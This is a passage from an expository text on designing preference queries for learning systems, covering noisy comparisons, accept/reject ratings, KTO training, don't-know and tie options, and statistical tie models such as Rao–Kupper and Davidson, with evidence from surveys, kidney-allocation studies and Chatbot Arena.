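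A Bayesian learner never rules a value out. It asks whether the utility is above the median of its current beliefs, a rule that *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces to Horstein's work on sending a number over a noisy line. In the example, the learner starts with a 50% belief that the utility is above 0.5, and the wrong first answer cuts this to 10%. It then asks at 0.28, 0.40 and 0.47. Three truthful yeses raise the belief to 18%, 32% and 58%, so the fifth question is at 0.57, on the correct side of 0.5. Another yes raises the belief to 92%. The learner has recovered from the wrong answer but can't yet estimate the utility to within 1/32. With 10% errors, each answer gives 0.53 bits, so getting the five bits needed takes at least nine or ten questions on average. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound of this form for long lists,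 plus some extra questions to check the result against its nearest neighbours.

The learner also needs an error rate for its updates. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* proves that the search converges when the assumed rate is somewhat higher than the true one, so overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it. A single rate is still a simplification, because some questions are harder than others. By the fifth question of the error-free search, the user is comparing a utility of 0.8 with a lottery worth 0.78 and is close to guessing. If the response model makes errors depend on the gap between the two values, the learner gives that answer less weight than the first.

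### Accept/reject ratings

With a thumbs-up button, users compare an option with a standard in their own heads. This makes the question easy to answer, and the answer shows whether the option is good enough, which comparisons between options cannot show. Adding 10 to every utility would not change any choice between two options, so a learner with only comparisons may find the best option with no indication that all of them are bad. A learner that could also show nothing, or write another explanation, would need the user's cut-off for what is good enough.

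The drawback is that the cut-off differs from person to person, and the learner usually doesn't know it. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies this in a model where everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes. In that model, a person's ratings separate two items only if the person's cut-off falls between the items. Someone who accepts everything above 0.6 gives a thumbs-up to both an item at 0.7 and an item at 0.8. If everyone had that cut-off, no number of ratings would show which of the two was better.

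Combining answers from people with different cut-offs can therefore produce a fine-grained ranking, but the learner has to find people whose cut-offs fall in the right places. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of n items requires a number of people proportional to n², whereas sorting by comparisons requires a number of questions proportional to n log n. For 100 items, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 people versus about 660 comparisons. A five-level scale would need only a quarter as many people as a thumbs-up button. If each item only has to be within a few ranks of its true position, the number of people grows in proportion to n.

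This suggests using ratings for a rough sort and comparisons for items that are close in quality. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) tested the idea in simulations. The task was to pick the best few of 10 to 160 items, such as job applicants, with a budget equal to four ratings per item. Simulated evaluators were right about 75% of single items and 85% of pairs, and each comparison used as much of the budget as two or three ratings. An algorithm chose each question in turn, and the researchers measured how much utility the final selection lost relative to the true best set.

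The algorithm used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, spread almost evenly at first. Then it moved to comparisons between items near the boundary of the selection. Ratings alone lost between 1.3 and 16 times as much utility as the mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When a comparison used as much as three ratings, the loss from comparisons alone increased by 57–167%, and the loss from the mixture by 43–88%. A simple rule of rating for half the budget and comparing for the rest did worse than the full algorithm in 22 of 24 set-ups, but by at most 29%.

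Goldberger and Rudi also gave the evaluators different cut-offs, half stricter than the algorithm assumed and half more lenient, which made no clear difference to the results. A shared bias was worse than this disagreement: when every evaluator was more lenient than assumed, the loss rose by 27% with 80 items and 21% with 160. The largest losses, of 41% and 74%, came when the evaluators were much more accurate than assumed. A few items collected several thumbs-ups, and the algorithm gave them too much certainty and started comparing before it had collected ratings for enough of the others.

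The case for mixing comparisons with ratings is weaker when comparisons use little of the query budget or every item matters equally. In simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026), comparisons alone did best by a very small margin when each used as much of the budget as a rating and the aim was to score all 100 items. The mixture did best when a comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings and the top items mattered most. At the largest budget, enough for a thousand ratings per item, the correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and above 0.9 for any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget.

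Both sets of simulations use an assumed value for the effort of a comparison relative to a rating, and researchers disagree about what that value is. Fageot and colleagues say that comparisons can be demanding because people must consider two items at once, while Villemaud and colleagues cite studies that found them less demanding than ratings. The difference may come from how long the items take to read or watch. Fageot and colleagues point out that comparing a new video with one the person has already seen adds little work.

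#### Training language models on accept/reject labels

Developers can also train language models directly on accept/reject labels. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after the psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it. The usual alternative at the time was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out how KTO does without pairs. It computes r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model now makes a response than a frozen copy does, and assigns a value to each labelled response:

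$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if accepted} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, β sets how sharply the value changes, and the two λs let the developer weight acceptances and rejections differently. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the copy. Training raises v, so accepted responses become more likely relative to this reference point and rejected ones less likely. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a successor method from 2025 that trains the model as a classifier of accepted and rejected responses. The method's loss is a proven upper bound on the loss DPO would have with pairs.

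Later tests show that training without pairs need not give worse results. *Bathys* (2026), a paper on training search agents, used the same pool of data for both methods and found KTO stronger and more stable than DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) also used one pool for both methods, and their results were within 0.012 of each other on all seven reported scores. But the labels in the coding paper recorded whether a program passed its tests, and those in *Bathys* came from training feedback and from contrasting stronger models' attempts with failed ones. Neither paper tests what happens when thousands of users each have their own cut-off.

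### Whether to force an answer

Both "A or B?" and thumbs up or down can leave the user no way to decline. The practical case for requiring an answer is strongest when the user is comparing two options. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, argue that people who must pick one of two ideas have to set priorities instead of saying they like everything equally, which is useful when a city has a limited budget. Each answer is also quick, so people can give as many or as few as they like. When the New York mayor's office used their website to collect ideas for a greener city, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses, about 22 each. The results are also hard to manipulate, because the website picks the pairs and a campaigner may have to answer many before a favoured idea appears. Adding a "don't know" button would not remove this protection.

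A forced choice also prevents users from skipping difficult pairs, which may prompt them to look more closely. But a user in a hurry can click at random with no more effort than skipping, and the learner cannot detect this.

This leads to the main objection, which is that a forced answer records a coin flip and a firm judgement in the same way. A user with w = 0.51 who guesses and a user with w = 0.95 who is certain can both produce the single entry "A over B". With repeated answers, the learner can allow for guessing in its response model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for language models that have to choose between two items. It assumes that the model flips a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry:

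$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

If α is 0.2, even an overwhelmingly better option wins only 90% of the time. A learner that ignored the coin flips would underestimate strong preferences, inferring a utility difference of 2.2 from that 90% even if the real difference were far larger. Because α is the same for every pair, fitting it shows how often the model guesses overall, but not on which pairs.

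The information missing from a forced answer matters less if the learner only needs an average. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that one comparison per person, from enough people, is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. It is not enough to show how widely people's utilities vary, which matters if the learner wants to avoid an option that a minority would hate. For that, the learner needs two comparisons from each person, or one graded answer that also shows whether the preference is strong. Although Salganik and Levy argue for making people choose, their website includes an "I can't decide" button.

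## Offering a don't-know answer: what people mean by it and when they use it

A user who presses "I can't decide" may like two explanations equally, or may not have read either. The learner receives the same reply in both cases, but only the first is evidence that w is near 0.5. The table lists six states that could lead a user to decline when comparing the thorough A with the short B.

| State | Example | What the learner should infer |
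|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A user has read both and would be equally happy with either. | w is near 0.5, and the choice matters little. |
| Conflict | A student with an exam tomorrow needs the detail in A but has no time to read it. | Both qualities matter a lot, so a compromise such as C is worth looking for. |
| No visible difference | B contains a subtle error that the user does not notice. | The options look equally good, but the user might prefer A after learning of the error. |
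| Missing knowledge | A patient does not know which explanation fits their type of diabetes. | Nothing about w. The learner should supply the missing fact and ask again. |
| No formed opinion | A new user has never thought about how long explanations should be. | There may be no stable w yet, and a forced answer could depend on the wording. |
| Unwillingness to make the effort | A paid annotator skips the question without reading. | Nothing about w. The question may be too much work. |

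Indifference and conflict are easy to confuse because a linear utility puts w near 0.5 in both cases. The learner can help separate them by slightly improving one option. If it adds one useful example to A, an indifferent user will probably choose A, but a conflicted user will still be torn.

Treating every don't-know answer as indifference can mislead the learner badly. Suppose w is uniform between 0 and 1, users with w between 0.4 and 0.6 always decline, and everyone else declines 20% of the time to save effort. Then only 56% of the people who decline have w between 0.4 and 0.6.

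People may also decline because the answer they want is missing. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* lists five reasons other than ignorance, collected by Krosnick and Fabrigar in 1997, why people choose "don't know" in surveys. They may have mixed feelings but no middle category to choose, or a neutral view but no neutral answer. They may not understand the question or the points on the scale, or they may want to save effort. Better answer sets could remove the first two reasons, and clearer questions could remove the next two.

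### What the wording of the buttons separates

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that A is better, B is better, it is a tie, or both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0%, so a single "can't decide" button in place of these two would have mixed two groups of almost equal size.

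Chen and colleagues model "both are bad" as a thumbs-down on both answers at once. If the voter sees the answers as having qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, and will accept nothing below r, the voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

After a tie, a developer could use either answer, but after "both are bad" the developer should look for a third answer. In larger sets, a "none of these" option can likewise let people reject every answer.

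The drawback is that r changes over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of fixed model versions and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely changed. The rise also appeared among voters they could follow for at least a month, so newcomers with higher standards do not fully explain it. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. A "both are bad" vote from 2023 therefore does not mean the same as one from 2024, while the meaning of a vote for A over B is much more stable.

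A learner can correct for much of this drift by continuing to show people some old, unchanged options. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes that named a winner, which suggests that many of these voters could still have said which answer was better. The button doesn't record that preference. Voters could record it with one more click if they were asked both which answer is better, with "about equal" allowed, and whether the better one is good enough. A visitor who asked for a computer program and cannot tell whether either answer works would still need a button such as "I can't judge". Without one, the vote may end up among the ties.

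### When people choose not to choose

*Indecision Modeling* (2020), a well-known kidney study, used a more unusual wording, "flip a coin". McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. All participants answered the same 15 questions. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

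The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%), ranging from 11% to 56% across the questions. If the people who chose the coin had been indifferent, forcing them to choose a patient should have split their votes about evenly. On the question with the most coin flips, 22 people chose the more popular patient, 5 chose the other and 35 chose the coin. Splitting those 35 evenly would have given the more popular patient 64% of the votes, but that patient received 90% in the forced group.

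Across all 15 questions, the more popular patients received 83% of the forced votes. In the group with the coin, they received 77% if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if coin flips are left out. Neither method reproduces the forced result, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both at the 1% level, although their test overstates the certainty because it treats votes as independent when each person cast 15. The two groups would match if about 71% of the coin flippers leaned towards the more popular patient.

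Many people therefore seem to have had a leaning they did not want to act on. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin chose to do so. They could see the difference, but may have thought it too small to decide who gets a kidney, or may not have wanted the responsibility. The leaning is useful for predicting forced choices, but a learner built to model what people consider fair should treat the coin flip as a real answer.

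#### Which explanations fitted

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues gave each person 40 random pairs of patients, fitted several models of indecision to half of the answers, and tested them on the other half. Of the 132 people who could choose the coin, 26 never did, so the analysis covered the other 106. Each model assigns every patient a utility and uses a different rule for when to decline to choose.

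| The person declines when | People it fitted best | Typical probability given to a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| The utilities are close | 29 | 43% |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 | 44% |
| The utilities are far apart | 11 | 41% |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 | 41% |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 39% |

Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. The percentages in the last column come from the models' median scores on the test answers. They are too close together to establish with much confidence why a particular person declined. A neural network fitted another 30 people's answers best, but it had mostly memorised them and did no better than guessing on new ones.

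The results still count against Zilberstein and colleagues' reading of "Too close to call", which assumes that everyone declines because the options are close. The rule about two patients with high utility is a plausible alternative, since both may seem to deserve the kidney. It fitted 22 people when the coin was available, but only 1 of 132 in a group that had to choose. The poor result for the last rule doesn't rule out conflict, because the rule is extreme. It would count a choice as difficult even if one patient were 40 years younger and had only one more drink a week than the other.

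#### Perception experiments

It is hard to show that a don't-know answer makes preference results more accurate, because preferences have no answer key. In perception experiments, the researcher knows the correct answer, such as which of two intervals contained a faint tone. In 2001, the psychologist Christian Kaernbach compared a procedure that allowed "don't know" with forced-choice and yes/no procedures for finding the weakest signal a person can detect. The procedure with "don't know" gave the most reliable estimates, and the advantage was largest for untrained participants.

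Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana later argued that undecided participants don't always guess evenly. If they tend to guess the first interval, a forced choice can make it look as if they hear better in that interval. The same problem could affect preference queries if undecided users tend to click the option on the left. However, perception experiments mostly involve people who can't detect a difference, so these experiments are little help in understanding users who are torn between options or have no opinion.

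### Whether the button invites people to avoid thinking

The main objection to offering a don't-know answer, which comes from survey research, is that people who have opinions may choose it to avoid the work of reporting them, which would waste information. Researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that will do instead of the best answer one could give. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested this explanation alongside another, that people without opinions may choose "no opinion" to avoid making one up, which would improve the data.

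The evidence came from nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education were the most likely to choose the "no opinion" option, and people chose it more often when they answered in secret, when the question came late in the survey, and when they put little effort into answering. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. If the people who chose it had no opinions, making them answer should have added random answers and reduced both consistency and responsiveness. Krosnick and colleagues conclude that offering "no opinion" may lose some real opinions without improving the remaining answers.

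#### Adding "would not vote"

Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, tested adding a don't-know answer to a yes/no question that included a price. Interviewers described a programme to protect Prince William Sound in Alaska from another oil spill like the *Exxon Valdez* spill. They then asked whether people would vote for it if it meant a one-time increase of $10, $30, $60 or $120 in their household's taxes. Of the 622 respondents, 300 heard only "for" and "against", and 322 also heard "or would you not vote".

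Adding a "would not vote" answer raised the share of people who took neither side from 6.7% to 17.7%. When Carson and colleagues counted everyone who took neither side as voting against, support was almost the same in the two groups, at 52.7% without the extra answer and 51.9% with it. The median household was willing to pay about $46 in both. Carson and colleagues conclude that most people who chose "would not vote" would otherwise have voted against.

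The study is too small to establish this. If half of the extra abstainers would otherwise have voted for the programme, support would have fallen by about 5.5 points, but the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 8 points. How the learner counts abstentions also matters. In the group with the extra answer, a cautious estimate of the average amount people would pay was $54 if the researchers counted abstainers as opponents and $67 if they left them out.

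Counting doubt as "no" makes some sense when "no" means that nothing changes and nobody pays. A user comparing explanations A and B has no such default. Carson and colleagues also point out that their respondents received 20 minutes of information and heard reasons to vote against the programme, so those who voted for it were probably fairly sure. They say that a "don't know" option often attracts another 20 to 25% of respondents in ordinary opinion polls.

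These two studies are also not independent. They share nine authors, and the *Exxon Valdez* interviews were probably one of the surveys that Krosnick and colleagues used.

#### What would reconcile the two sides

Both sides expect less informed people to choose "don't know" more often, either because they have no opinion or because forming one takes them more effort, so the finding about education cannot show which side is right. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, looked for effects that the two explanations predict differently. They asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered a random half of them a "don't know" answer.

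If people without opinions guess when they have to answer, forced answers should move the result towards 50–50, especially on obscure issues. If people choose "don't know" only to save effort, the balance between support and opposition should stay the same. On most issues the balance hardly changed, and where it did, the change was generally one to three percentage points. The effects were concentrated among people who knew little about politics and on issues that get little attention. People who had the option and did not use it were also more confident in their answers. This is weaker evidence, since the option could have drawn away people with real but weak opinions.

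Forcing people to answer can change the gaps between groups even when it changes the overall result little. Suppose 80% of people with an opinion support a policy, and everyone in a well-informed group has an opinion. In a less informed group, 40% have no opinion and guess at random. Forced answers would show 80% support in the first group and 68% in the second, although support among people with opinions is the same in both. Elkjær and Wlezien found that forcing answers substantially affected such gaps for the more demanding questions. One respondent answered "don't know" to a question about the federal estate tax, was later asked it again without that option, and wrote to them that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

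So both sides can be right about different questions. A direct test is to ask people who decline which option they would pick if they had to, then ask them again later. If their two forced answers agree much more often than chance, they had a leaning that the don't-know button left unrecorded. Agreement no better than chance would mean the button was keeping noise out of the data. The learner should allow a reasonable amount of time between the two questions and change the order of the options, so that people do not answer from memory.

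### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) extend the concern about people without opinions to the training of language models. In *Position*, they argue that developers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before deciding how to combine their answers. They distinguish among "non-attitudes", which have no preference behind them; preferences that people construct on the spot and that depend on what they happen to notice; measurement errors, such as misreading the task; and genuine preferences.

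Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100 rather than choosing between options. In PRISM, where people rate replies from language models, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores differed that much in 36% of 673 pairs, though the paired prompts were less alike. One PRISM annotator saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

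Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave the same exchange scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The sample includes only these unstable scores, so the 57% can't be applied to all annotations. The classification also depended partly on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues define a non-attitude as a response to material that gives no plausible basis for a preference, so all the unstable scores for generic material unsurprisingly fell into that category.

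Unstable answers can still affect the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise. But part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

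Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies remain among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention does not fully explain them. A don't-know answer might have caught some of these inconsistencies, but we can't tell from either dataset how many.

The button's wording would also matter. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that ties are not noise, because an annotator can value two responses equally. If several annotators choose "tie", they agree, whereas an even split between A and B may mean that they strongly disagree. A reward model should learn from a genuine tie that the responses deserve similar scores, but it should learn nothing from a non-attitude. An annotator who has only a "tie" button may use it in both cases, so a developer who wants to separate them needs to offer "equally good" and "no opinion" as different answers.

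### When the respondent is a language model

Researchers sometimes test queries on language models that simulate users. This is risky for don't-know answers, because a model can describe a user as indifferent and still choose as if the user had a preference. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a user would choose a bright orange phone case or a muted grey one. They varied only what they told the models about the user's attitude to risk, and measured how far the choice of colour shifted.

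When a simulated user was described as preferring muted colours, changing the user's described attitude to risk almost never shifted the model's choice noticeably. When the user was described as having no colour preference, the same change shifted the choice noticeably in 38–76% of 477 test cases, depending on the model. When asked directly, the models often correctly identified the stated indifference. A forced choice from a simulated user can therefore reflect the model's own associations, such as a link between risk-taking and bright colours, rather than anything in the description.

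Adding an answer for indifference did not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues report that either the choices continued to shift or, with OLMo-2-32B, the model largely stopped responding to the attitude to risk even on questions about risk, where it kept only 13–29% of the original effect.

In kidney dilemmas, models had the opposite problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models the option to flip a coin and also tried "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney" and "both patients are too similar". The models rarely chose any of these, whereas people expressed indecision across most scenarios. Testing on simulated users could therefore lead a designer to remove a don't-know option that real users would choose in 30% of their answers.

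## Turning don't-know answers into estimates

Suppose a user compares explanations A and B many times, picks A 73% of the time and B 5% of the time, and answers "about equal" the other 22%. The Bradley–Terry model assigns probabilities only to picking A or picking B. The learner can drop the "about equal" answers, count each one as half a win for A and half a win for B, convert each one into a range of possible weights, or use a response model that gives "about equal" its own probability. These methods can give different estimates of how much the user prefers A.

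### Dropping or splitting the answer

If the learner drops the "about equal" answers, A wins 94% of the remaining comparisons, which corresponds to a utility difference of 2.7 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner instead counts each "about equal" answer as half a win for each option, A wins 84% of all the comparisons and the difference falls to 1.7, because every split answer pulls A's share towards 50%.

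Christiano and colleagues used both treatments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early study of training a reward model on human comparisons. People watched two short clips of behaviour and could say that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers turned "equal" into a label that gave each clip half the credit, and discarded "can't compare". Training on a split label means minimising

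$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \sigma(-d)$$

where d is the utility difference and σ is the logistic function. This quantity is smallest when d = 0, so a split label pushes the two scores together, which would be wrong for "can't compare".

Chatbot Arena's rankings have also counted a tie as half a win for each side, according to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured how much this choice matters there. For each pair of models with at least 200 votes that named a winner, Lee calculated a margin, which is how far the preferred model's share of the votes exceeds 50%. A tenth of the pairs had a margin below 0.133 when Lee dropped ties. That cut-off fell to 0.105 when ties counted as half-votes, and to 0.093 when they all counted against whichever model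 came first in a fixed order. The number of votes needed to detect such a margin 90% of the time rose from 186 to 300 and 385. (Lee's main analysis, which also drops ties, puts the first cut-off at 0.082, so the changes are more informative than the levels.)

The comparison makes dropping ties look slightly better than it is, since the 186 votes exclude ties. If a fifth of votes are ties, people have to cast about 230 votes to get 186 with a winner. Lee's reason for dropping ties is still sound when the only question is which model people prefer, because a tie favours neither side. But a tie can show how close the two options are, which is useful when a learner is estimating weights.

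### Turning the answer into a band

Vayanos and colleagues read "indifferent" as a band, as Zilberstein and colleagues do, but its margin ε comes out of the fixed total of errors that they allow across all the answers. If the errors are random shocks to the utilities with standard deviation s, they suggest setting that total for K questions to

$$\Gamma = 2 s \sqrt{K}\; \mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2p - 1)$$

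where p is the desired probability that the total is large enough and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which comes from the normal distribution. For ten questions, shocks of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the total is 0.74.

When all answers share one total, repeating the same answer narrows the range of possible weights. One "indifferent" about A and B could use up the whole 0.74, which leaves w anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87. Ten such answers must split the total, so each difference can be at most 0.074 and w must be between 0.46 and 0.54. This is reasonable if indifference is a random error, but not if the user doesn't notice small differences. A user with w = 0.58 has a utility difference of 0.16 and might say "indifferent" every time. By the fifth answer the differences add up to 0.8, which exceeds the total, and the learner rules out the true weight. The fixed margin that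 Zilberstein and colleagues use for "Too close to call" avoids this because it applies to each question separately.

Vayanos and colleagues also proved that if the learner must choose all its questions in advance and wants the best guarantee for the worst possible answers, removing "indifferent" from the answer set changes neither the best questions nor the guarantee. The learner can therefore plan as if the user will always choose A or B. With the same allowance, "A" leaves every weight for which A is at most ε worse than B, and "B" leaves every weight for which B is at most ε worse than A. "Indifferent" leaves only the weights that satisfy both conditions, so it narrows the weights at least as much as either choice would have.

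### Giving the answer its own probability

A band excludes every utility difference outside its limits, so a careless "about equal" can rule out the true one. Two older response models avoid this by making the probability of the answer depend on the utility difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces both to studies of paired comparisons.

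#### Rao–Kupper: a threshold of perception

In 1967, Rao and Kupper argued that some judges cannot detect small differences. To see how their model works, start with the Bradley–Terry model and suppose the user perceives the difference d plus a random error that follows a logistic distribution. Under Bradley–Terry, the user picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Under Rao–Kupper, the user picks A only when it is above a threshold η, picks B when it is below −η, and otherwise answers "about equal". The probabilities are

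$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(d - \eta), \qquad P(\text{B}) = \sigma(-d - \eta)$$

$$P(\text{equal}) = 1 - P(\text{A}) - P(\text{B}) = (e^{2\eta} - 1)\, P(\text{A})\, P(\text{B})$$

When η = 0, the user never answers "about equal" and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When η = 1 and the utilities are equal, the user picks A 27% of the time, B 27% of the time and "about equal" 46% of the time. If A's utility is higher by 2, the percentages become 73, 5 and 22, the same as for the user at the start of this section. If this model is right, that user's utility difference is 2, so dropping the ties overestimated it (2.7) and splitting them underestimated it (1.7).

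#### Davidson: a fixed ratio between the options

Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio between the chances of picking A and B to depend only on their utilities. Bradley–Terry satisfies the axiom, with a ratio of $e^d$. Rao–Kupper violates it, since at a difference of 2 its ratio is about 15, while $e^2$ is 7.4.

To keep the ratio, write the chance of A as $k e^{d/2}$ and the chance of B as $k e^{-d/2}$. Davidson added the requirement that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of these two chances, which is k. Call the constant of proportionality ν. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1,

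$$P(\text{equal}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

Under this model, a learner that drops the ties still estimates the difference correctly, because ties reduce the probabilities of choosing A and B by the same proportion. The user at the start would have a difference of 2.7. Whether dropping ties distorts the estimate therefore depends on which model is right. Answers about one pair cannot show which one is, because both models can reproduce 73/22/5 exactly.

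Answers about several pairs can show which of the two models fits better, because ties become rare more quickly under Rao–Kupper as the utilities move apart. In the table, ν is 1.72 so that both models give 46% ties at equal utilities.

| Utility difference | Rao–Kupper: A / equal / B | Davidson: A / equal / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% / 46% / 27% | 27% / 46% / 27% |
| 2 | 73% / 22% / 5% | 57% / 36% / 8% |
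| 4 | 95% / 4% / 1% | 80% / 19% / 1% |

Part of the contrast comes from scale, since a learner using Davidson's model would fit larger differences to the same answers. But when A beats B by the same ratio as in Rao–Kupper's middle row, Davidson's model still gives 29% ties, compared with 22% for Rao–Kupper.

#### What one answer then adds

If the utilities in the running example are again multiplied by 5, a Rao–Kupper threshold of 1 corresponds to the earlier tolerance of 0.2. A learner that starts with no information and receives "about equal" raises the probability it assigns to w being between 0.4 and 0.6 from 20% to 44%. A hard band would have raised it to 100%. Because users can now make errors, the comparison's expected information gain is 0.69 bits, less than half of the 1.52 bits it gave when they made no mistakes. Including the third answer is still worthwhile, since a forced choice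 under Bradley–Terry with the same utilities gives only 0.54 bits.

#### One threshold may not be enough

Both models use a single number, the threshold, to set how readily people declare a tie. Ameli and colleagues tested this on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes about 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. Both models had errors of more than 10% when fitted to the ties. They then gave each pair of chatbots its own threshold, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot, which reduced the errors by a factor of about 100.

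Some of that improvement comes simply from having more parameters. One version has 20 tie parameters for each chatbot, 2,580 in total, while the original has only one. The best-ranked chatbots stayed in much the same order whichever model Ameli and colleagues used. A better tie formula is therefore useful for predicting ties, but it may make little difference to a developer who only wants to know which chatbot is best.

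### When one person reports indecision

These models assume that people decline when the utilities are close, so they cannot distinguish indifference from conflict. Flanigan and Si separate the two in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Their model calculates two sums for options x and y:

$$r = \sum_j w_j\, |x_j - y_j|, \qquad \kappa = \sum_j w_j\, (x_j - y_j)$$

The quantity $r$ adds up the sizes of all the weighted differences between the options, whichever option each one favours. The quantity $\kappa$ lets opposing differences cancel, so it is the ordinary utility difference. A person is indifferent when $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$, which means that nothing important separates the options. A person is conflicted when $r$ is above that threshold but the absolute value of $\kappa$ is less than a fraction $\tau_\kappa$ of $r$, which means that strong reasons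 on both sides nearly cancel.

For the thorough A and the short B, r is 1 for every user and κ is 2w − 1. With both thresholds at 0.25, a user with w between 0.375 and 0.625 is conflicted, and nobody is indifferent. If B is replaced by a slightly less thorough copy of A, with features (0.9, 0), r is at most 0.1, so everyone is indifferent.

#### Errors from forced answers

Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people, each with their own weights on five features, who answered questions such as which of two candidates should receive a resource. The learner looked at 50 random pairs before each question and asked about the one with the highest estimated information gain. It always assumed that answers followed Bradley–Terry. The simulated people did follow it when they had a clear preference, but when they were indecisive they chose in one of three other ways:

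- They flipped a coin.
- They went by their most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate.
- They picked the candidate most similar to themselves.

With both thresholds at 0.25, the error in the estimated weights was 14–24% of the largest possible error. Decisions made from these weights were usually still good. On average, they lost 0.5% of the available utility when people had flipped coins, 1.1% when they had used their most important feature, and 2.6% when they had favoured candidates like themselves. In the worst case Flanigan and Si could construct, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39%.

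The coin flips added noise but did not bias the weights, while the other two habits produced systematic errors. When people fell back on one feature, the learner overestimated the weight of the person's most important feature in 38 of 40 runs. When they favoured candidates like themselves, the weights moved towards their own characteristics in 35 of 40. More forced questions would not remove these errors, because the new answers would bias the weights in the same way.

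#### Faster learning from indecision

A second test used 100 questions to compare ways of handling indecision. As a benchmark, Flanigan and Si included ideal forced answers from people who followed the Bradley–Terry model even on the hardest pairs. The table shows the results with both thresholds set to 0.4. At that setting, a user comparing A and B would be conflicted for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. The largest possible weight error is 2.

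| Treatment | Weight error after 100 questions | Average utility lost after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Use the indecisive answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Drop the indecisive answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

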